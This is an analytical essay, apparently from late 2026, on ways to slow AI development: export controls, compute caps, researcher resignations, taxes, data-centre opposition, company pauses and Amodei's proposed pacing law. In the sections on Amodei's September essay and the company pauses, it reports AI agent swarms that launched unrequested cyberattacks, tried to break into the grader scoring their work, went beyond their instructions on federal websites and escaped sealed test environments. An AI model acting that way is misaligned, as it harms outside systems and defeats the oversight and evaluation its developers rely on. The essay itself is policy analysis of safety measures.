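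The American government has since closed some of the gaps. Exporters have needed a licence since 16 November 2026 to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The new rule also bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy. McGuire expects Congress to pass further measures by the end of the year, including a ban on selling ASML's older immersion lithography machines to China. The new rule came four years after the first broad controls, which suggests that limits on chips can take years to make effective.

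Export controls are also a poor way to slow AI as a whole. They hold back China but leave American companies, which lead the field, free to continue. They give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would be harder for others to monitor. Huawei's chips, which come from such a chain, made up about 6 per cent of AI chips sold in 2025. A shared cap would need many of the same registers and inspections, but the Chinese government would have a reason to help enforce it.

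### Methods that need far less compute

A compute cap covers more than a ban on agents because it slows both agentic and non-agentic systems. It could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover and the risk from people who use AI as a weapon. It would fail if somebody found a way to build dangerous AI with less compute than the cap allows.

Peter Barnett considers this possibility more speculative than continued progress with existing methods, and almost impossible to reverse. Nobody seems to have directly estimated its probability in print. The closest figures are for how quickly methods would improve after AI took over AI research. Ho gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate of about a millionfold gain in the first year after full automation, if the company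 goes as fast as it can.

After a 100,000-fold efficiency gain, a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take 10<sup>21</sup>, which one H100 could complete in about a month. If a planner sees a 50 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research while the cap is in force, Ho's figure implies a 7.5 per cent chance of such a gain, and Redwood Research's median implies at least 25 per cent.

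Both figures probably overstate the danger to a cap. If the new methods worked only in very large training runs, they would not help someone with a single chip. A cap on total chips would also leave automated researchers with less compute for their experiments. But AI that can do research needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so it could keep searching for methods that need less compute after large training runs had stopped. A cap is therefore most likely to last if it takes effect before anyone has trained such a system.

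## Restricting researchers, ideas, money and electricity

Limits on some of the other inputs to AI already exist, although few of the people behind them were trying to delay AGI.

### Drawing researchers away

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer lc proposed on LessWrong that people who expect AGI to kill everyone should try to persuade the researchers building it to stop. The post, *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, compares this with Israel's attempts to delay an Iranian nuclear weapon. Israel builds missile defences, but it also sabotages facilities, seeks sanctions and encourages nuclear scientists to defect, because each year without an Iranian bomb is valuable even if Iran eventually builds one. lc wanted an organisation that would talk to AI researchers politely and repeatedly, test which approaches worked and help people find other careers.

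lc had already tried this on EleutherAI, a non-profit group that released large language models for anyone to use. After about an hour of argument, some of the team admitted that publishing one of their technical advances had been a mistake, and the group soon began using its models for alignment research. lc didn't know whether the conversation had any lasting effect. EleutherAI's members also agreed beforehand that AGI was dangerous, so they were probably easier to persuade than most researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind.

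Readers objected that Iran has few nuclear engineers, whereas AI companies can hire from many neighbouring fields. lc replied that only a few organisations were making real progress towards AGI. But lc conceded that delaying tactics would probably fail once everybody knew that $1 billion to $10 billion was enough to build it. Several companies now spend more than that and openly aim to automate AI research, so the proposal is weaker than it was in 2022.

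If a tenth of all capability researchers left for good, research would slow by about 5 per cent, again assuming that its pace varies with the square root of effort. An AGI four years away would then arrive less than three months late. If those researchers all left the same company, the delay could last no longer than it took the company's nearest rival to catch up.

### Who leaves and who stays

In late 2026, people who want a global pause argued over whether AI company employees should resign. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), a writer on AI and other subjects, criticises a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which holds that safety-minded employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or alignment. Alexander also wants a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. If it does, he thinks the best remaining hope is a leading company with strong safety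 researchers and managers who listen to them, and that resignations would remove those people.

With invented numbers, suppose a company has 1,000 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, and 70 of the capability researchers and 30 of the safety researchers resign. The company loses 7 per cent of its capability staff and 30 per cent of its safety staff. A campaign aimed only at capability researchers, as lc intended, would avoid much of the loss of safety staff.

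Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who quit and raise the alarm do get attention. He accepts that an extreme version of the campaign could hurt the fallback plan, but expects moderate versions to help it on balance, though he isn't sure. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a company pause in which capability researchers stay at the company but move to alignment and product work.

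Many employees have put pressure on their companies and governments without leaving. In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, puts the number at about 1,337, including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories don't promise to stop anything. They say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The same pressure may make managers unwilling to act when an employee objects to the pace, even if they sympathize.

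Senior researchers have the most influence, but even theirs is limited. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes an employee's attempt in February 2026 to get Google to stop supplying the Department of Homeland Security. The employee asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for help, and Dean suggested emailing three of the company's top executives. The employee thought that losing Dean would be a disaster for Google, but that no chief scientist could keep getting their way by threatening to quit. Asking a company to slow its main product would be a much bigger request than asking it to give up government contracts.

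The main advantage of persuading employees to quit is speed, because a resignation takes effect within weeks. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 and wants most non-technical people in AI safety to choose campaigns that could succeed within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic recommends three such campaigns, one of which is to persuade the AI companies to slow down without government involvement.

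### Replacing people with AI

AI can already replace some of the people who leave. Clark describes an experiment in which researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The people who wrote the papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission and rejected both results, giving one the lowest rating, "Strong Reject". The agents managed the engineering, but they committed early to a few approaches, had trouble abandoning the ones that failed and contributed nothing new.

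Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since released better models than the one in the experiment. But the pattern fits METR's finding that AI is weakest at open-ended work. A company would therefore find it easier to replace a departing engineer than a researcher who is good at choosing what to study. A campaign would cause the most delay by winning over a few of these researchers, but they also have the most money and reputation at stake.

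Their colleagues could partly cover for them. Clark recalls an Anthropic experiment in which agents made good progress on a safety problem once a human gave them promising directions. If one researcher with good judgement can direct hundreds of agents, a company needs few such researchers, and losing half of them matters less than when each could supervise only a small team.

### Keeping ideas secret

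A company that stops publishing its methods forces its rivals to work them out themselves. Such secrecy slows the leading company only to the extent that it relies on ideas from outside. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a tenfold gain in efficiency, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses. If published work from outside supplied half of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and then disappeared, progress would fall to about 71 per cent of its old pace. An AGI four years away would arrive about 20 months later. If outside work supplied only a tenth of the gain, the delay would be about three months.

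The smaller figure is probably more realistic now, because the leading companies already keep most of their important methods secret. Further secrecy would mainly hold back academics, small companies and developers who release their models openly. It could also do harm if companies withheld safety findings too, or if outsiders could no longer check their claims.

Ideas also spread without publication, when researchers change jobs or when spies and hackers steal them. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, from Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner rejects a pause and wants America to build superintelligence first, but he also complains of "amateur startup security" at AI companies. Better security therefore has support from people who oppose slowing AI, which makes it one of the easiest measures on the list to adopt. It would give the leader more time to spend on safety before a rival caught up,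 though it would not slow the leader.

### Limiting research by law

A legal ban on research into more efficient methods could slow AI more than secrecy would, because it would also apply to the leaders. On the same assumptions, if compute kept growing but methods stopped improving, progress would slow to 41 per cent of its current pace, and AGI that was four years away would arrive nearly six years late. Even if methods now improve only threefold a year, a complete ban would cut the pace to 59 per cent. A ban would also stop better methods from weakening a cap on computing power each year.

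Such a ban would be very hard to write and enforce. In the United States, free-speech law makes it hard for the government to stop people publishing ideas. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to block a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the rules violated free speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, but by then the government was relaxing the rules.

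Governments have more freedom to restrict experiments than to restrict papers. From 2014 to 2017, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Withholding public money would hardly affect AI companies, which pay for their own research, so a government would have to restrict their experiments directly.

Inspectors would then need to tell forbidden experiments from permitted ones. A technique that makes training more stable helps both a company that wants a cheaper model and one that wants a more predictable model. Small experiments are nearly impossible to find, since they need only a few chips and look like any other computing job. Large ones are easier to find, and the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop. A rule on how companies use their largest clusters could therefore stop much of the important research without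 censoring anyone. It would miss breakthroughs made on a small budget, which automated researchers make more likely.

### Making AI development more expensive

Taxes, lawsuits and liability all slow AI by raising its cost. Because the compute used for training grows about fivefold a year, a company makes up for a single rise in price quickly. If a tax multiplies the price of compute by m and companies keep to the same budgets, the delay is

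ln(m) / ln(5) years

A 50 per cent tax would delay companies by about three months, and a tax that doubled the price would delay them by about five months. Even a tax that raised the price tenfold would delay them by less than a year and a half. A government would have to raise the tax every year to keep slowing AI.

Liability is better targeted, because only developers who cause harm pay. Its weakness is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. A company worth $100 billion could lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would close this gap. Some insurers already refuse to cover losses from AI, so such a rule might in practice ban the riskiest systems until their developers could persuade someone to insure them.

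Copyright suits have cost AI companies money without stopping them. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It had raised $13 billion from investors a few days earlier. The judge had ruled that training on books the company had bought was lawful, which gave developers a reason to buy their books. That is a small expense next to their chips. A ruling that all training needs permission would restrict developers more, but they would license what they could or rely more on text generated by their own models.

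### Would a crash help?

A collapse in investment would cut spending far more than any likely tax. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) called preparing for a crash "our best bet". OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing at least $5 billion a year and risked losing users to cheap models. Remmelt argued that in a crash, their executives would be distracted and short of money, journalists would turn against them, and people harmed by AI could win restrictions that the companies had been strong enough to block.

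This plan's weakness is that campaigners can't choose when a crash happens. If the chance were 10 per cent a year, a crash would have a 34 per cent chance of happening within four years, but only a 10 per cent chance within the 12 months that Jurkovic thinks matter most. Campaigners would still have to get their laws passed afterwards. Voters who had just watched AI companies fail might also doubt that AGI was coming, so they would probably care more about jobs, copyright and data than about limits on dangerous models.

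Google and other profitable companies would survive a crash and could buy the failed companies' chips cheaply. Research would probably slow, but companies that don't depend on investor confidence would do a larger share of it.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes nearly the reverse argument, that restrictions would cause a crash. In this account, only better chips and growing investment push AI forward, and investment depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period without money or interest. Only the slow improvement of chips would remain, and people might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. As evidence that markets take fright easily, wolajacy points to their reaction to the recent crisis over Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

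wolajacy is probably right that a pause would reduce investment, and the effect could be large. If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving by 49 per cent a year, a hundredfold increase in training compute would take between 11 and 12 years instead of just under three. But methods would improve as well, which wolajacy's two forces leave out. With a tenfold yearly gain from methods, progress would continue at about 69 per cent of its present pace, though it would be slower if better methods themselves depend on compute.

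The claim that AI would never recover is much weaker. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times, even though AI could then do almost nothing that people would pay for. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of a halt lasting extremely long. Grace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again, but acknowledges that, since so many others disagree, this view may be missing something.

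Remmelt and wolajacy both assume that investors' confidence is fragile. If they are right, restrictions and a crash would each make the other more likely, and a government that wanted only a six-month pause might get one that lasted for years. Someone who thinks a short pause is best would see that as a serious drawback, but someone who thinks alignment needs a decade would see it as an advantage.

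### Electricity and land

Local opposition to data centres has grown faster than any other constraint on AI. People object mostly to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of green space. An early report by the research group Data Center Watch, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found 142 activist groups in 24 American states. Data Center Watch counted 396 active groups by the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

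The value of the affected projects also rose steeply in Data Center Watch's later counts. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the tracker's 2025 total, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give its 2026 figures. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that a second tracker, Relae, counts only the projects that opposition ended outright.

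| Period | American projects | Announced value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, blocked or delayed | | $156 billion | The Online Citizen |
| January–March 2026, blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026, blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| July–September 2026, cancelled only | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

These are announced investments, some of which developers might never have made, and a project that starts a few months late counts as much in the first three rows as one that never starts. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) found another problem in the early figures. Several large "blocked" projects had faced no local opposition, and the developer had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby, so the computing power only changed location. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the other blocked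 projects also moved.

Many local governments have also adopted moratoria, which stop them from approving new data centres for a set time. More than 300 were in force across 45 states in early November 2026 (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). Researchers at the University of Virginia counted 196 adopted between June and August, but only 28 in September. The most common length is one year.

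Voters strongly support such limits. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 local measures decided by 4 November favoured tighter controls. State governments have been more cautious. Maine's House came within one vote of a statewide ban early in the year, and New York later began the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). But *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that in August governors and legislators elsewhere hesitated to copy New York.

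So far the moratoria have hardly slowed construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on a project-by-project check by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Developers plan about 21 gigawatts of data centres in the areas concerned, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, are likely to be late. The count leaves out a separate pause in Texas. Most of the other projects are outside the exact area a moratorium covers, already have the permit it would withhold, or won't need one until it has expired.

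SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. If all 2.3 gigawatts were due that year, the moratoria would delay about 6 per cent of the new capacity. If total computing power would otherwise grow 2.6-fold in the year, as the world's AI capacity recently did, losing 6 per cent of the additions would set it back by only about two weeks.

Shortages of electricity matter more. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the data-centre capacity due that year might be late (Data Center Frontier, *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*). The causes were a combination of insufficient power, slow permits and local opposition. By the same arithmetic, a shortfall of that size would put computing power about two and a half to four and a half months behind, if the late sites eventually opened.

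A government that wanted to slow AI could lengthen these delays by refusing grid connections to the largest sites. Officials could do this quickly, and it would affect agentic and non-agentic AI alike. But it would leave existing data centres running, and developers could build their own gas turbines or go to another state. Local opponents might also drop their objections if a developer paid for new power lines and used less water, since most of them never set out to stop AI. Developers who gave up on building in America might go to countries that welcomed them, where a later cap on computing power would be harder to enforce.

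## Slowdowns by AI companies and national law

An AI company can slow its own work within days, since its managers decide when each training run starts and who may use the resulting model. Legislation takes longer, but it binds companies that wouldn't slow down voluntarily. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading companies said they wanted slower progress, and Dario Amodei asked Congress to require it.

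### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September for two reasons. He believed that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also worried because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI start-up Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the "grader" that scored their work. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

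He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

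Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Embedded evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR the access of embedded evaluators. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Evaluators from SecureBio and Accenture have since joined them, according to Johnson (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

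### Five principles for a federal law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
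3. Evaluators with employee-like access work inside every frontier company.
4. A significantly more capable model may not help to improve later models until a waiting period has passed.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could use a defined administrative process to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. States could pass stricter laws in most areas.

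Amodei considered two methods for the fifth principle. The government could cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, or stop them at each threshold until their safeguards were good enough. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Amodei suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted.

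Dario Amodei's preferred method depends on whether someone can tell when safeguards are good enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland prefers caps on research compute. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can evaluate a safety argument. However, a cap gives a company no reward for making its models safer, and regulators would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

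### The speed limit on self-improvement

The fourth and newest principle is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor then does the same. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He doesn't want to forbid all use of AI in AI research, since companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. The law would set a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model could work on its successors, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

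A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because the company's older models keep working. Suppose the old model makes research a times as fast as people could do it alone, and the new one makes it b times as fast. A wait of W days then costs

delay = W × (1 − a/b)

If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait delays research by 90 × (1 − 2/2.5) = 18 days. If the new model makes research 20 times as fast, the same wait delays it by 81 days. The rule therefore slows research only slightly while AI improves in modest steps, and much more if each model greatly outperforms the last, which is when a runaway would be most dangerous.

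Lifland estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Median delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

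Lifland calls the assumption about small improvements generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of slightly better models to its researchers without ever having to wait. Closing that gap requires measuring capability in a way that adds up small improvements.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei has praised perplexity, a measure that OpenAI proposes. In its ordinary sense, perplexity describes how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity in this sense would be a poor trigger for the speed limit on its own, because reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

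Enforcement would also need evaluators inside the companies. A regulator can see when a company releases a model but not which models its researchers use internally, so the evaluators would probably have to check. They would also have to distinguish capability research from safety research.

### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Safety and security staff may use a new model immediately, but nobody may use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

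Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining, or initial training, of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It wants to use the time to improve the models' alignment and to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident prompted the delay, and the company may extend it.

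Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models during the delay, so the next training run will start later but with better methods.

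Staff transfers may matter more. Dozens of technical employees have left the main capability teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now doing the same. If together they made up a tenth of the capability researchers, research would slow by about 5 per cent under the square-root assumption used earlier for resignations. Unlike people who resign, those who transfer also add to the company's safety work.

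### What the other companies said and did

Parekh recalls that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed with the September essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

OpenAI stopped a training run two weeks later. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company had just disclosed several incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, they found public information held by the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

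OpenAI paused training for the second time that year after its agents again escaped a sealed test environment. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and the security upgrades made after that attack failed to prevent the new escape, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). These pauses show that a company can stop training within hours of deciding to. They also show that companies tend to pause to repair a specific fault after something has gone wrong.

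In mid-November OpenAI followed Anthropic's lead on evaluators by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. However, OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that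 they think every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same.

Altman wrote that the limits should rise over time "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow", in a statement that Landymore (2026) reproduces in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay by Downes (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a rule that requires proof before each step could hold a company back for years. But the rule has no effect until somebody sets a first limit and gains the power to enforce it.

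Neither Google DeepMind nor Musk's SpaceXAI seems to have announced a comparable delay. In an interview published the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind's head credited self-improvement for the company's gains.

### Whether progress has slowed

Nothing in the public record shows a slowdown yet. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was available by late October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the pause in releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, less than eight weeks after it stopped training its latest models.

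Between June and November, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose at about 29 points a year, twice the earlier rate. This figure rests on a single jump, so it is weak evidence of a new trend, but it is not evidence that AI companies are holding back.

A real slowdown might not be visible yet, because companies had probably done much of the work on their November models before Amodei's first essay appeared. Anthropic's next generation, whose pretraining should have begun in November, will be a better test. A late release would be weak evidence of a slowdown unless the model's capabilities also fell below the trend.

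### Why one company's pause may only change the leader

Unless other companies follow, a pause by the leading company can delay the first dangerous system by at most the length of its lead. If the company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops all work for six weeks, the delay is six weeks and it keeps a lead of two or three weeks. If it stops for six months, the delay is only two months, because the rival then builds the system first.

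Amodei hopes that rival companies will copy responsible practices, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". A company first shows that a practice is possible, then makes its rivals want to adopt it. He asks recruits who joined because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the field.

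The evidence since September supports him on measures that demand little of a company. OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did, and Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from that autumn, advocated similar steps across the industry. No company appears to have copied a more demanding measure, such as the postponed training run, although that postponement is only days old. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the deeper objection that Anthropic's example draws rivals into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be responsible, which is a bad bargain if even the most responsible company is nowhere near safe enough.

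### Competition law

An agreement to slow down together would remove much of the companies' fear of losing the lead, but it could break the law. American competition law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

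Companies can still exchange safety research, and each can announce its own delay and hope others respond. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. A joint promise not to train models above a certain size would be much riskier without such an assurance or a new law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

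In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree on the pace of research could also agree on prices or on how to keep out newcomers. A law that orders every company to wait avoids the problem, because companies don't have to agree with their competitors.

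### Investors and the stock market

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days later it announced the training delay, and the shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85.

So investors didn't punish a six-week delay. They may have thought it too short to matter, or expected the proposed rules to restrain Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would respond to a year without new models.

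They would also have trouble forcing Anthropic to speed up. A trust elects most of its board, and a company of the seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, October 2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit.

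Anthropic's spending commitments are a greater constraint. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company can pay them only if it keeps growing quickly, and a long pause would make that growth harder even if every shareholder supported the pause.

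### The charge of self-interest

Before either essay appeared, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* described Amodei's fears as a convenient way to crush the competition. The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a more careful case. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was worried enough to write an essay but not to delay the stock listing. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties.

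Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His second essay also answers some of Karpf's criticism. He now wants the government to be able to block training, companies to remain liable in court, and states to remain free to go further. A company that only wanted to burden its smaller rivals would be unlikely to propose a law that applies to frontier companies alone.

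Still, a joint slowdown would suit Anthropic. If every company has to wait 90 days, the leader stays in front, and the September essay says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule can serve both the public and the company that proposed it, but Anthropic's interest is a good reason to have somebody other than the AI companies write and enforce the details.

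Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the opposite criticism, that the company is giving up far too little. Even if six more generations of models come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the loss of human control, waiting 14 days each time adds only 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because older models would keep working during each wait. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and objects that Amodei supports the longer waiting period only if competitors must observe it too.

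### Delaying release and delaying development

American policy has so far focused on the release of models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before the public, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

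The June order against Anthropic is the best evidence that a government can act against a specific model within days. It is less useful as a precedent for slowing development, because export law governs the transfer of technology to foreigners and so applies more easily to released products than to a training run inside the United States. Outsiders also can't judge how well the administration's AI testing framework works, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

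If a company finishes a better model every three months and holds each one back for 30 days, the public gets every model a month late, but the models improve as quickly as before because the company can use each one to build the next as soon as it is ready. The delay may slow development slightly by postponing revenue. It also protects the public from misuse and gives people who defend computer networks time to prepare, but it does almost nothing about a model that escapes control inside the company.

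| Measure | What it delays | Length | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Release | Up to 30 days | Voluntary on paper |
| Export-control order against Anthropic | Public use of two models | 19 days | Ended on 1 July |
| Anthropic's wait for better misuse detection | Release | Until detection improves | In effect |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | One stage of development | At least six weeks | In effect |
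| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model in capability research | 14 days per model | Experiment |
| Amodei's legal waiting period | The same | 60–90 days or more per model | Proposal |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training, internal use and release | Until safeguards catch up | Proposal |

Johnson's news article presents Anthropic's six weeks as a delay in releasing its latest model, but the six weeks apply to training its next one. The pause in releases is separate and has no fixed end.

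### Bills before Congress

Amodei has long complained that legislation is slow. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He was already arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Anthropic's own lobbying was less ambitious. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates judged it weaker than the main bill already there (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.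 The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough".

Amodei takes a stronger position on all three points in his November essay. The backlash may have changed his mind, or the company may have circulated what it thought could pass. Either way, legislators will learn more from the text Anthropic supports next than from the essay.

Amodei also backs the existing MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which Mowshowitz discusses as part of his answer to worries about China. The bills are meant to hold back China, so they wouldn't slow American companies.

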